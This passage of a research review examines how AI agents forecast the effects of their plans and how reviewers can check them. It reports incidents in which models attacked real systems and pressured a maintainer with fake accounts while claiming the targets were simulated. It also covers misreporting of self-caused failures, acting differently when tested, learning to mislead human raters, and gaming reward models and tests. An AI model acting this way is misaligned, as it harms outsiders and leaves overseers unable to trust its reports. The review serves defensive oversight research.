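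Most of the benefit seems to have come from changes in how the model searched for an action. The three trained versions all considered more alternatives than the untrained model, and they spent 2 to 3 percent of their steps repeating actions in loops, compared with about 25 percent for the untrained model. In one task, a model trained on wrong observations predicted that heating an apple in the microwave would not work. It considered the stove, then returned to the microwave anyway and heated the apple.

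The table shows results from tests in which the model could choose from a list of possible actions. Without the list, the model trained on correct observations completed only 9 percent of tasks in a single attempt, while the other two trained versions completed about 14 percent. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, training on correct observations raised prediction accuracy from 37 to 72 percent, but single-attempt success rose only from 0.7 to 1.7 percent.

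The rise from 33 to 40 percent on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence that better foresight caused better action. The Qwen team could still be right despite these results, because its model was larger and trained differently, and the mail server example shows how a correct prediction can help an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. An agent may also complete many tasks without being able to predict accurately what its actions will do, so a reviewer cannot use its success rate to judge its forecasts.

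### Forecasting world events

World events are a harder test because the forecaster cannot run a command to find the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds tournaments in which AI systems and people assign probabilities to future events. In spring 2026, for example, they forecast how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, called bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

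| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 94 percent of the time. The improvement since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance, but the one since 2025 was large.

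Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result for the best ten is weak evidence of how an ordinary AI system would do.

Another benchmark gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer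 questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. In its example about the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. The company also says that AI systems have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but the institute's reliance on forecasts from 2024 is still a weakness. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because the people and the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

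The tournaments show that an AI system can put a useful probability on an uncertain event, which almost none of the US environmental statements in Culhane's audit did. But somebody else wrote the questions and defined what would count as an answer. An agent forecasting the effects of its own plan has to think of the questions itself, so it can omit an effect. Tournaments can't measure such omissions, so they don't show how much of this ability carries over to an agent's own plans.

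The tournament bots also gained nothing by predicting a particular outcome, such as high sales for Tesla, while an agent may get its plan approved by predicting little damage. Developers had built the best bots for forecasting, with news searches and several models. A programming agent that writes two sentences about the risks of a database change probably does less work on its forecast.

### Judging their own work

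An agent that proposes a plan also predicts, at least implicitly, that it can carry the plan out. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after each attempt. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time gave themselves a 77 percent chance on average.

With a gap this large, a reviewer could approve only plans that the agent gave more than a 75 percent chance of success and still see most of them fail. The estimates could still be useful if the agent gave higher probabilities to the tasks it later completed, because the reviewer could then rank the plans or correct for the usual overconfidence. The researchers also found that agents were better calibrated when asked to look for bugs than when asked whether the work was correct.

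The research group Epoch AI has tested how well models carry out tasks from its own office. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be especially serious in a consequence forecast. When Epoch asked it to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, even though it had evidence that its own error had caused them.

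Someone who reads only the summary of such an experiment would probably accept the finding. A reviewer would have to look at the settings or the failed runs to catch the mistake. Environmental reviewers face the same difficulty with figures from a company's consultants.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

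This preference matters for plan review because developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. If models favour their own output, a copy of the agent may approve the agent's plans too readily. The copy may also have the same gaps in knowledge that caused the agent's mistakes. Hong's tasks come from a single research organisation, so the size of the preference could differ in other kinds of work.

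### Impact statements drafted with AI

AI models can now draft documents as long as an environmental impact statement, but finding out whether the forecasts are right takes much longer. Until a project has been running for some time, researchers can test only parts of the models' work.

In *RAG vs. Long Context*, Phan, Acharya and colleagues (2024) asked five models questions about existing US impact statements and compared several ways of supplying the text. The models answered more accurately when a search system picked out relevant passages than when they received the whole document. Many did better on yes-or-no questions than on questions that required them to solve a problem.

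The models in that study are now old, and today's would probably score higher. A higher score would still show only that a model can find and explain what a statement contains. The statement for Newington Forest wrongly predicted that stray bullets were impossible, and a model could answer every question about it correctly while repeating that error.

A model that learns to write statements from past examples may also learn their weaknesses, such as unsupported confidence in safeguards. Its statements might still score well on a quality checklist.

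AI could be more useful for looking for omissions. Few specialists have time to consider every cell in a large interaction matrix, while a model could produce a short answer for each in minutes. Someone would still have to check how many of the effects it listed were real and how many were false alarms. Researchers could start by testing it on old projects whose unexpected effects are known, although the model's training data may describe those effects.

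### The 2026 incidents

All the tests so far measure whether an AI system can predict what will happen. In 2026, AI developers and a government institute also investigated cases in which models harmed or tried to harm outsiders. These cases show how a model may use or ignore a prediction when it acts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected them to the real internet.

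The models therefore started with a false description of their situation, and the people who ran the tests were responsible for that. But the models had evidence that the description was wrong. In a case involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the environment contained clear signs that the internet was real. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation and carried on with the attack.

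Anthropic then edited the record of that case to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and tested how the model would continue. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. The company found that its models had kept to the narrow aim of solving the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two problems with the models' behaviour, apart from the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

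Motivated reasoning here means that a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. If it concludes that the target is simulated, it can finish its task on the assumption that the attack hurts nobody. This error resembles a forecast that favours approval, except that the model did not have to persuade anybody else.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access for a hacking challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs with several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21 percent), and one to the other models, out of their combined 79.

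In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The institute then recreated the situation in a simulation to repeat the test without risk to anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model again often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. They also asked the model directly about the same situations, and it frequently attacked even in those where it answered that an attack would harm real people.

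The researchers also told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, the correction should have helped. The model may have disbelieved the correction or given too little weight to the harm.

These replays are hard to interpret because the targets are simulated, and a model may notice. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to a situation they believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated. They found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 showed them most strongly.

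We cannot use the incidents to estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking and the models' tasks were to break into systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other cases as severe as the four it had reported. The search relied partly on Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious records, so it may have missed some cases.

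The most important result for plan review is that Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers. A reviewer could ask an agent whether an action would hurt anyone, receive a correct answer, and wrongly conclude that the agent would avoid the action. Che and colleagues found a milder mismatch in household tasks, where large changes in prediction accuracy had little effect on what the agents achieved. An accurate forecast helps the reviewer decide whether to allow a plan, but the agent may not take that forecast into account once it starts work.

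### How training on approval could slant forecasts

Developers train agents by rewarding some outputs more than others. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever a user approved its plan, the agent could learn to write forecasts that win approval, whether or not they are accurate.

Suppose a plan has a 10 percent chance of destroying data that somebody needs. Users approve the plan 60 percent of the time if the agent mentions this risk and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the agent gets one point in training for each approval, it averages 0.6 points when it mentions the risk and 0.9 when it leaves the risk out. Training strengthens whatever wording earns more points, so it would favour leaving the risk out, even if no one intended to reward omissions and the agent had no plan to deceive.

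Unlike the selection effect that makes approved mines look better on paper than they turn out to be, training on approval changes the forecaster, so its next forecast may be more slanted than the last.

An experiment found evidence that training on human approval can have this kind of effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models to give answers that people like. People with limited time judged answers that the models gave before and after this training. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for computer programs. The experiment did not test consequence forecasts, which may be even harder to judge because the outcome hasn't happened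 yet.

An AI reviewer can have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to how other language models are built. They estimate that 25,600 tests of such proposals would take more than a million hours of computing and cost over $16 million. Testing every proposal was therefore too expensive, so they used a second model to predict how much each one would help and rewarded the first model according to that prediction.

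The average reward then has two parts:

predicted gain = real gain + overestimate

During training, a proposer can raise its predicted gain by making better proposals or by making ones that the second model overrates, and its reward is the same either way. When Lin and colleagues left the second model's evidence unchanged throughout training, its rankings eventually became worse than random. A reviewer that is accurate on ordinary proposals may therefore become unreliable once a proposer has trained against it.

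To address this, they carried out some of the proposals that the second model rated most highly, measured the results and gave them to that model as evidence for later predictions. This largely preserved that model's ability to rank proposals. The trained proposer then produced larger average improvements than GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. Still, in one of the two groups of tasks, 39 percent of the trained proposer's proposals made the target model worse.

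The method works because Lin and colleagues could measure a proposal's real gain by training a model. The harm from an agent's plan may be harder to measure, and it may be too dangerous to carry out the plans with the most attractive forecasts just to check those forecasts. A developer could test some plans on copies of a system instead.

Another approach is to reward forecasts for accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For the plan with a 10 percent risk, the expected score is 0.09 for an honest forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of zero risk.

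An honest forecast of 10 percent scores only 0.01 better on accuracy than a forecast of zero, while leaving out the risk gained 0.3 points in approvals in the example above. If the developer combined the two rewards, accuracy would need about 30 times the weight of approval for the honest forecast to earn more. The accuracy advantage disappears if people notice only half of the losses, because the recorded risk is then 5 percent and both forecasts earn the same score. A developer who wants honest forecasts would do better to keep approval out of the forecaster's reward, and would also have to look hard for harm.

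An agent can also influence approval through its earlier actions. For example, it might choose an easy test and later cite the passing result as evidence for its plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. MONA bases each step's reward only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of whether it is a sensible step towards the longer goal.

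In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests because passing them later raised its reward. Training with MONA removed that incentive by not rewarding the test-writing step when the program later passed. However, an agent trained this way may fail to learn a good strategy if the overseer does not see its value in advance.

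Training an agent with MONA would give it less reason to arrange the evidence for a later review. It does much less to discourage misleading forecasts that win immediate approval, because the agent is still rewarded based on the overseer's judgement of that step. If the overseer prefers plans with no stated risks, the agent can learn to leave the risks out.

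## How should an AI agent's forecast be written and reviewed?

An AI agent should forecast specific effects that somebody can check later, and the reviewer should look for evidence against the forecast before approving the plan. Researchers have tested several ways of checking AI agents' plans, mostly in simulations. The advice on how to write the forecast comes mainly from audits of environmental statements.

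### A vague forecast and a better one

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database, which holds 2.4 million records, to a new system. The agent inspects both systems and asks for approval with this forecast:

> The migration should finish quickly with minimal disruption. Some records may need minor cleanup. I will take backups where possible and can roll back if necessary.

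Almost nothing could prove this wrong. "Some" could mean 50 records or 50,000, and "where possible" lets the agent skip the backup, just as it let companies skip safeguards in the statements Singh and colleagues reviewed. A better forecast, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Effect | Forecast | Check by |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot log in | 80% chance of 10 to 25 minutes, 10% chance of longer | Sunday evening |
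| Records arrive with a missing or altered field | 80% chance of 200 to 1,500 records, 10% chance of more | Monday evening |
| Another program fails because it still reads the old database | 15% chance | 35 days later |
| The agent damages the data and has to restore a backup | 2% chance | 35 days later |

The forecast applies if the agent starts at 2 a.m. on Sunday and nobody else changes the database during the move.

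Each effect now has a quantity or a clear yes-or-no outcome. Few of the forecasts in Culhane's US audit had numbers, and almost none had the numerical probabilities that an auditor needs to check calibration. Each effect also has a deadline, unlike many of the British predictions. The 35-day period is long enough for a failure in a monthly report to show up.

The agent should attach few conditions to its forecast and say what it expects if one of them fails, because unmet conditions made more than half of the British predictions untestable. It should also say where each number came from, since a range from a rehearsal on a copy of the database deserves more trust than a guess. None of the companies in the US mine study had tested how well their safeguards would work.

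### Safeguards, assumptions and fresh approval

The reviewer needs one forecast without the safeguards and another with them, because the mine forecasts that assumed working safeguards missed nearly all the polluted mines. For the shop, the most serious harm is permanent loss of the data. If there is a 2 percent chance that the agent damages the database, the chance of permanent loss depends on the backup:

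| Backup | Chance that restoring it fails | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Assumed to work | 0% | 0% |
| Made but never tested | 10% | 0.2% |
| Restored on a spare machine as a test | 1% | 0.02% |

An agent that writes "a backup removes the risk" is assuming the zero risk shown in this table. The reviewer should ask for a risk estimate that includes the chance that the restore fails, based on the organization's record of restoring backups.

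The plan should also list what the agent assumes about its environment, and how it checked each assumption:

- No other program writes to the old database on Sunday morning. The agent read four weeks of connection logs.
- The new system stores accented names correctly. The agent copied 10,000 records and compared them.
- The monthly billing report will read from the new system. The agent has not checked, because it has no access to the accounting software.

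The unchecked assumption is the most useful part of the forecast to a reviewer, who can ask the accounts team about it. HUD stated no assumption about who would use the firing range near Newington Forest.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that treats an agent's assumptions in a similar way. The system writes each assumption as a claim that a certain action, under a certain condition, will have a certain result. Before running an experiment, it fixes which results would count for or against the claim. If the condition was not in place, the result counts as inconclusive. The event that first suggested a claim never counts as evidence for it. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, an agent with this system completed 66 percent of tasks, compared with 43 percent for a matched version that could not use what it had learned. The comparison covers the whole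 system, so we do not know how much of the gain came from stating the assumptions clearly.

Finally, the plan should name the changes that require fresh approval, since later changes can escape a full review, as they often did at British Columbia's mines. The shop's agent should stop and ask again if:

- customers have been unable to log in for 30 minutes
- more than 1,500 records have changed
- one of its assumptions proves false
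- it wants to skip or replace a safeguard
- it wants to change a system that the plan does not name
- it is ready to delete the old database, which removes the way back

The reviewer should compare the new request with the original forecast. Otherwise a raised limit could hide a missed forecast, as it could at the Brucejack mine.

Software can enforce some of these rules. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that carries out an agent's plan in a game one action at a time. After each action, it compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. But the agent also had direct access to the game, so it could bypass the program. The shop should therefore let its agent reach the database only through such a program.

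A refusal should rule out an effect, not just reject a command. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. An instruction such as "Do not change the billing records" is harder to get around than a refusal of one command that would change them.

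### Testing a plan before acting

An agent can find evidence for a bad plan if it looks only for support. Asked to split a dinner bill among the people who attended, it might confirm the amount and the guest list, and then charge someone who had cancelled by message. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, use this example to introduce BLACKSWAN, a method that makes an agent look for evidence against its own action. In the shop's case, it would work like this:

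1. **Expect.** The agent drafts an action that would change something and predicts the result, such as "every paying customer will be in the new table".
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It may have chosen the wrong records, missed some, used a wrong value, overlooked something already in the system, or misread the request. Here it might suspect that customers who pay by invoice are in a separate table.
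3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on each doubt, using only commands that read data. It then marks the doubt as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle without acting.
4. **Decide.** If the evidence confirms any doubt, the agent rewrites the action. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The researchers tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across nine simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, an agent with BLACKSWAN completed 84.7 percent, 14.9 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, it completed 81.5 percent, a lead of 25.2 points.

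They also varied two parts of the method separately, with extended reasoning off:

| Question the agent asks | Doubts written down before testing | Doubts formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Are its requirements met? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the agent had to state its doubts before checking them, probably because an agent that raises doubts as it checks them tends to choose ones it can easily dismiss. A reviewer could likewise write down questions about the migration before reading the agent's supporting evidence.

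Every agent's most common mistake was leaving out a required change. BLACKSWAN left out 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for a method that checked whether an action's requirements were met. But failing to take a required step is different from failing to forecast an effect, so we cannot conclude that BLACKSWAN would have found the forgotten billing report.

Two of BLACKSWAN's rules suit a benchmark better than a live database. If an action still has a confirmed fault after three rewrites, BLACKSWAN runs the last version anyway. It also runs actions with doubts that the agent could not settle. The shop's agent should instead stop if a confirmed fault remains, and show the reviewer any unsettled doubts. The method also costs between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks, depending on the model and on how the researchers counted.

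If checks use a lot of resources, an agent has to choose among them. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of checks, each of which takes a step it could have used for the task. For the migration, the agent should use its checks on the assumptions that could cause the most damage if wrong.

A reviewer can also look at actual changes instead of a forecast. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. For example, a harmless-looking command to install a program may run a script that deletes files. In 40 percent of the reports where the researchers could tell, users could not fully repair the damage, although people may be more likely to report severe cases.

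Their solution is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. The shop could similarly migrate a copy of the database and give the reviewer a list of every altered record.

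Making changes temporary does not undo an email the agent has sent or a password it has read. *Qwen-AgentWorld* proposes using AI models to simulate how the environment would respond to operations that nobody can safely rehearse. A simulated result is still a forecast, so it should not count as an observation.

### Correcting a forecast with past results

Reference class forecasting corrects a forecast by using the errors in earlier forecasts for similar projects. It has three steps:

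1. Collect similar past projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest that 20 to 30 are usually enough to start.
2. Work out how far each outcome differed from its forecast.
3. Adjust the new forecast by the errors in that group.

Suppose the shop has records of 40 earlier migrations. Half of the outages lasted at most 1.4 times as long as forecast, and 80 percent at most 2.2 times. If the agent's best estimate is 15 minutes, the corrected forecast is a 50 percent chance that the outage lasts at most 21 minutes and an 80 percent chance that it lasts at most 33. The agent gave only a 10 percent chance of an outage longer than 25 minutes, so its range was too narrow.

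The British government has used the method for transport budgets since the early 2000s. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, planners who wanted an 80 percent chance of staying within budget had to add 32 percent to the estimate for a road and 57 percent for a railway. The promoter of Edinburgh's second tram line estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent, for a total of about £320 million. An engineering firm reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament added the railway figure of 57 percent instead and got £400 million.

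Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how planners weakened the correction for the Edinburgh tram project. In 2005, the planners wanted to classify the tram as standard civil engineering, a group with smaller past errors that contained only three projects, all roads. They also reduced the allowance for optimism from 44 to 24 percent, citing untested improvements in risk management. They claimed to be more than 95 percent certain of staying within the available funding, although based on past rail projects, the risk of exceeding it was 20 percent. The tram eventually cost 52 percent more than planned.

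An agent could weaken the correction in the same way by calling a database migration a routine settings change, so the reviewer, not the agent, should choose the comparison group. The reviewer should accept a smaller correction based on a new safeguard only if somebody has tested it.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun in the UK fell from 38 to 5 percent after the method became mandatory. The UK also did better than its target for finishing projects within budget, while the United States, where the method had not caught on, did worse. The 38 percent figure came from a separate government study, so other differences between the projects may explain part of the fall. A smaller overrun also doesn't mean that projects became cheaper, because raising a budget shrinks the overrun even if the project costs the same.

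Forecasters may also learn to offset the correction. If the shop's agent expects the reviewer to multiply every outage estimate by 1.4, it can submit a lower number. The reviewer should keep updating the comparison group so that any new bias soon appears in the data.

Simply telling a model to think about past cases may do little to improve the accuracy of its forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked four models to start from the historical frequency of similar events. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These models are now old, and they had to recall or guess the frequencies. A reviewer who supplies the actual records gives the agent information it may not have.

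Reviewers should make a similar correction for agents' overconfidence about their own success. If plans that an agent rates at 90 percent succeed only 60 percent of the time, the reviewer should treat its next 90 percent estimate as 60 percent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' estimates were still useful for ranking tasks.

### Scoring forecasts and sampling plans

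After the migration, an auditor can compare the agent's probabilities with what happened by averaging the Brier score over its *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose everything went well except that the billing report failed at the end of the month:

| Event | Stated chance | Happened | Squared difference |
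|---|---|---|---|
| Outage longer than 25 minutes | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| More than 1,500 altered records | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Another program failed | 15% | Yes | 0.7225 |
| Agent had to restore a backup | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The average score is 0.186. An agent that gave every event a zero percent chance would have scored 0.25, which is worse. If the billing report had kept working, the original forecast would have scored 0.011. A single plan can therefore make the same forecaster look poor or excellent, so the shop should average scores over many plans.

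The scores also depend on how common the events are. If 5 percent of a large set of possible harms occur, a forecaster who gives each one a 5 percent chance will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about individual plans. The agent's forecasts help tell safe plans from dangerous ones only if they beat that score.

A Brier score covers only the events in the forecast. To find omissions, auditors have to start from what happened, as Morrison-Saunders did in Western Australia. They could look through error logs and customer complaints to check whether the agent had forecast each problem. Auditors can't do this for every plan, but they can do it for a random sample.

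If 5 percent of plans contain an omission, the chance that a random sample of *n* plans includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 59 plans, this is 95 percent. If only 1 percent of plans contain an omission, the auditors need to sample 299 for the same chance. If 5 percent do but the auditors notice the omission in only half of those, they need 119 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one.

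Finding an omission is easier than measuring how common omissions are. If auditors find omissions in three of 59 sampled plans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. The auditors should choose the sample after the work is complete, so that the agent cannot take extra care with the plans they will examine.

### Who should review the forecast?

The cheapest reviewer is the model that wrote the plan. It tends to rate its own work more favorably, but changing its instructions can help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues told agents to search for faults before estimating whether a programming task had succeeded. This reduced calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. It also roughly doubled the cost. The GPT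 model did not get better at telling successes from failures, so its estimates became less overconfident but no more useful for choosing between plans.

A different model may have different blind spots and can send difficult cases to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

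| Who decided | Share of excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and sent the rest to a person | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance | 40% |

The model had sent all seven excessive actions to a person, so every failure in that group happened because a person approved the action. People who set rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. But nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and participants may have considered some of the actions helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Yan also recruited some people only for the group with rules, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

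An independent body could judge only the forecast, as the Dutch commission does, and leave the decision to someone else. It would have less reason to overlook a risk in order to get the shop's migration finished. But Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that outside experts can be optimistic too, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends that independent reviewers also use data from past projects.

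For the migration, the shop could combine these reviewers. Software would compare the records, a model from another developer would look for reasons for doubt, and a person would make the decision. A separate team would audit a sample of completed plans. Small changes that the shop can easily undo could go ahead after the automatic checks alone.

### Which advice has researchers' support from AI agents?

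| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Write down doubts before checking them | Tested on agents in simulated apps |
| State assumptions as testable claims | Tested on agents in simulations, as part of a larger system |
| Hold changes until someone accepts them | Tested on agents working with files |
| Tell the reviewing model to look for faults | Tested on agents in programming tasks |
| Stop when a result differs from the forecast | Used by agents in games |
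| Include quantities, deadlines and conditions | Inferred from environmental audits |
| Forecast with and without safeguards | Inferred from the mine study |
| Correct forecasts with past projects' errors | Inferred from transport budgets; prompts alone gave little gain |
| Use an independent body to judge forecasts | Inferred from Dutch practice |
| Audit a random sample for omissions | Inferred from environmental audits and sampling theory |

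### Objections to plan review

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so because they are tired or need to keep working, rather than because they trust it more. It recommends that approval prompts show whether the user can undo an action. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

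Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to keep reviewers attentive. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the excessive actions they saw. The shop could test its reviewers' attention by occasionally giving them a plan with a known fault. It should also let them see the underlying evidence, because attackers may design harmless-looking summaries to win approval, according to the Singapore document.

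An agent can learn to meet the format requirements without writing a useful forecast. It could invent precise numbers, or give a range so wide, such as an outage of between one minute and three days, that it is almost never wrong. It could also list a serious risk, such as one to the billing report, among 200 trivial ones. The reviewer can make this harder by choosing the questions, such as how likely the outage is to exceed 30 minutes, and by asking for the five most serious risks in order. Random audits would catch some invented numbers, and they would work better if the developer did not reward the agent for getting its plans approved.

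**Forecasts of rare disasters are almost impossible to score.** If the true chance of permanently losing the database is 1 in 5,000, a forecast of exactly that would have an average Brier score only 0.00000004 better than a forecast of zero. Even 40 migrations without a disaster would be consistent with a risk as high as 7 percent per migration.

The shop can instead measure the steps that would lead to a disaster. It could try to restore a backup every week and record how often this fails. It can also limit the possible damage by moving 24,000 customers first and keeping the old database until the new one has worked for a month. Both approaches help even if nobody knows the exact probability of a disaster.

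**A review is worthwhile when it saves more than it costs.** Suppose a review takes £50 of staff time and prevents half of the damage that plans would otherwise cause. For a plan with a 2 percent chance of causing £20,000 of damage, the review prevents an average of £200 of damage. For a change to a temporary file with a 0.1 percent chance of causing £20 of damage, it prevents an average of one penny. The shop should review the first plan and let the second go ahead without review.

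Waiting can also be dangerous, for example if the old database has a security flaw that criminals are already using. US environmental statements must consider doing nothing, and an agent's plan should too. The reviewer could then compare the 2 percent chance of damaging the data during the move with the chance of a break-in during another week on the old system.
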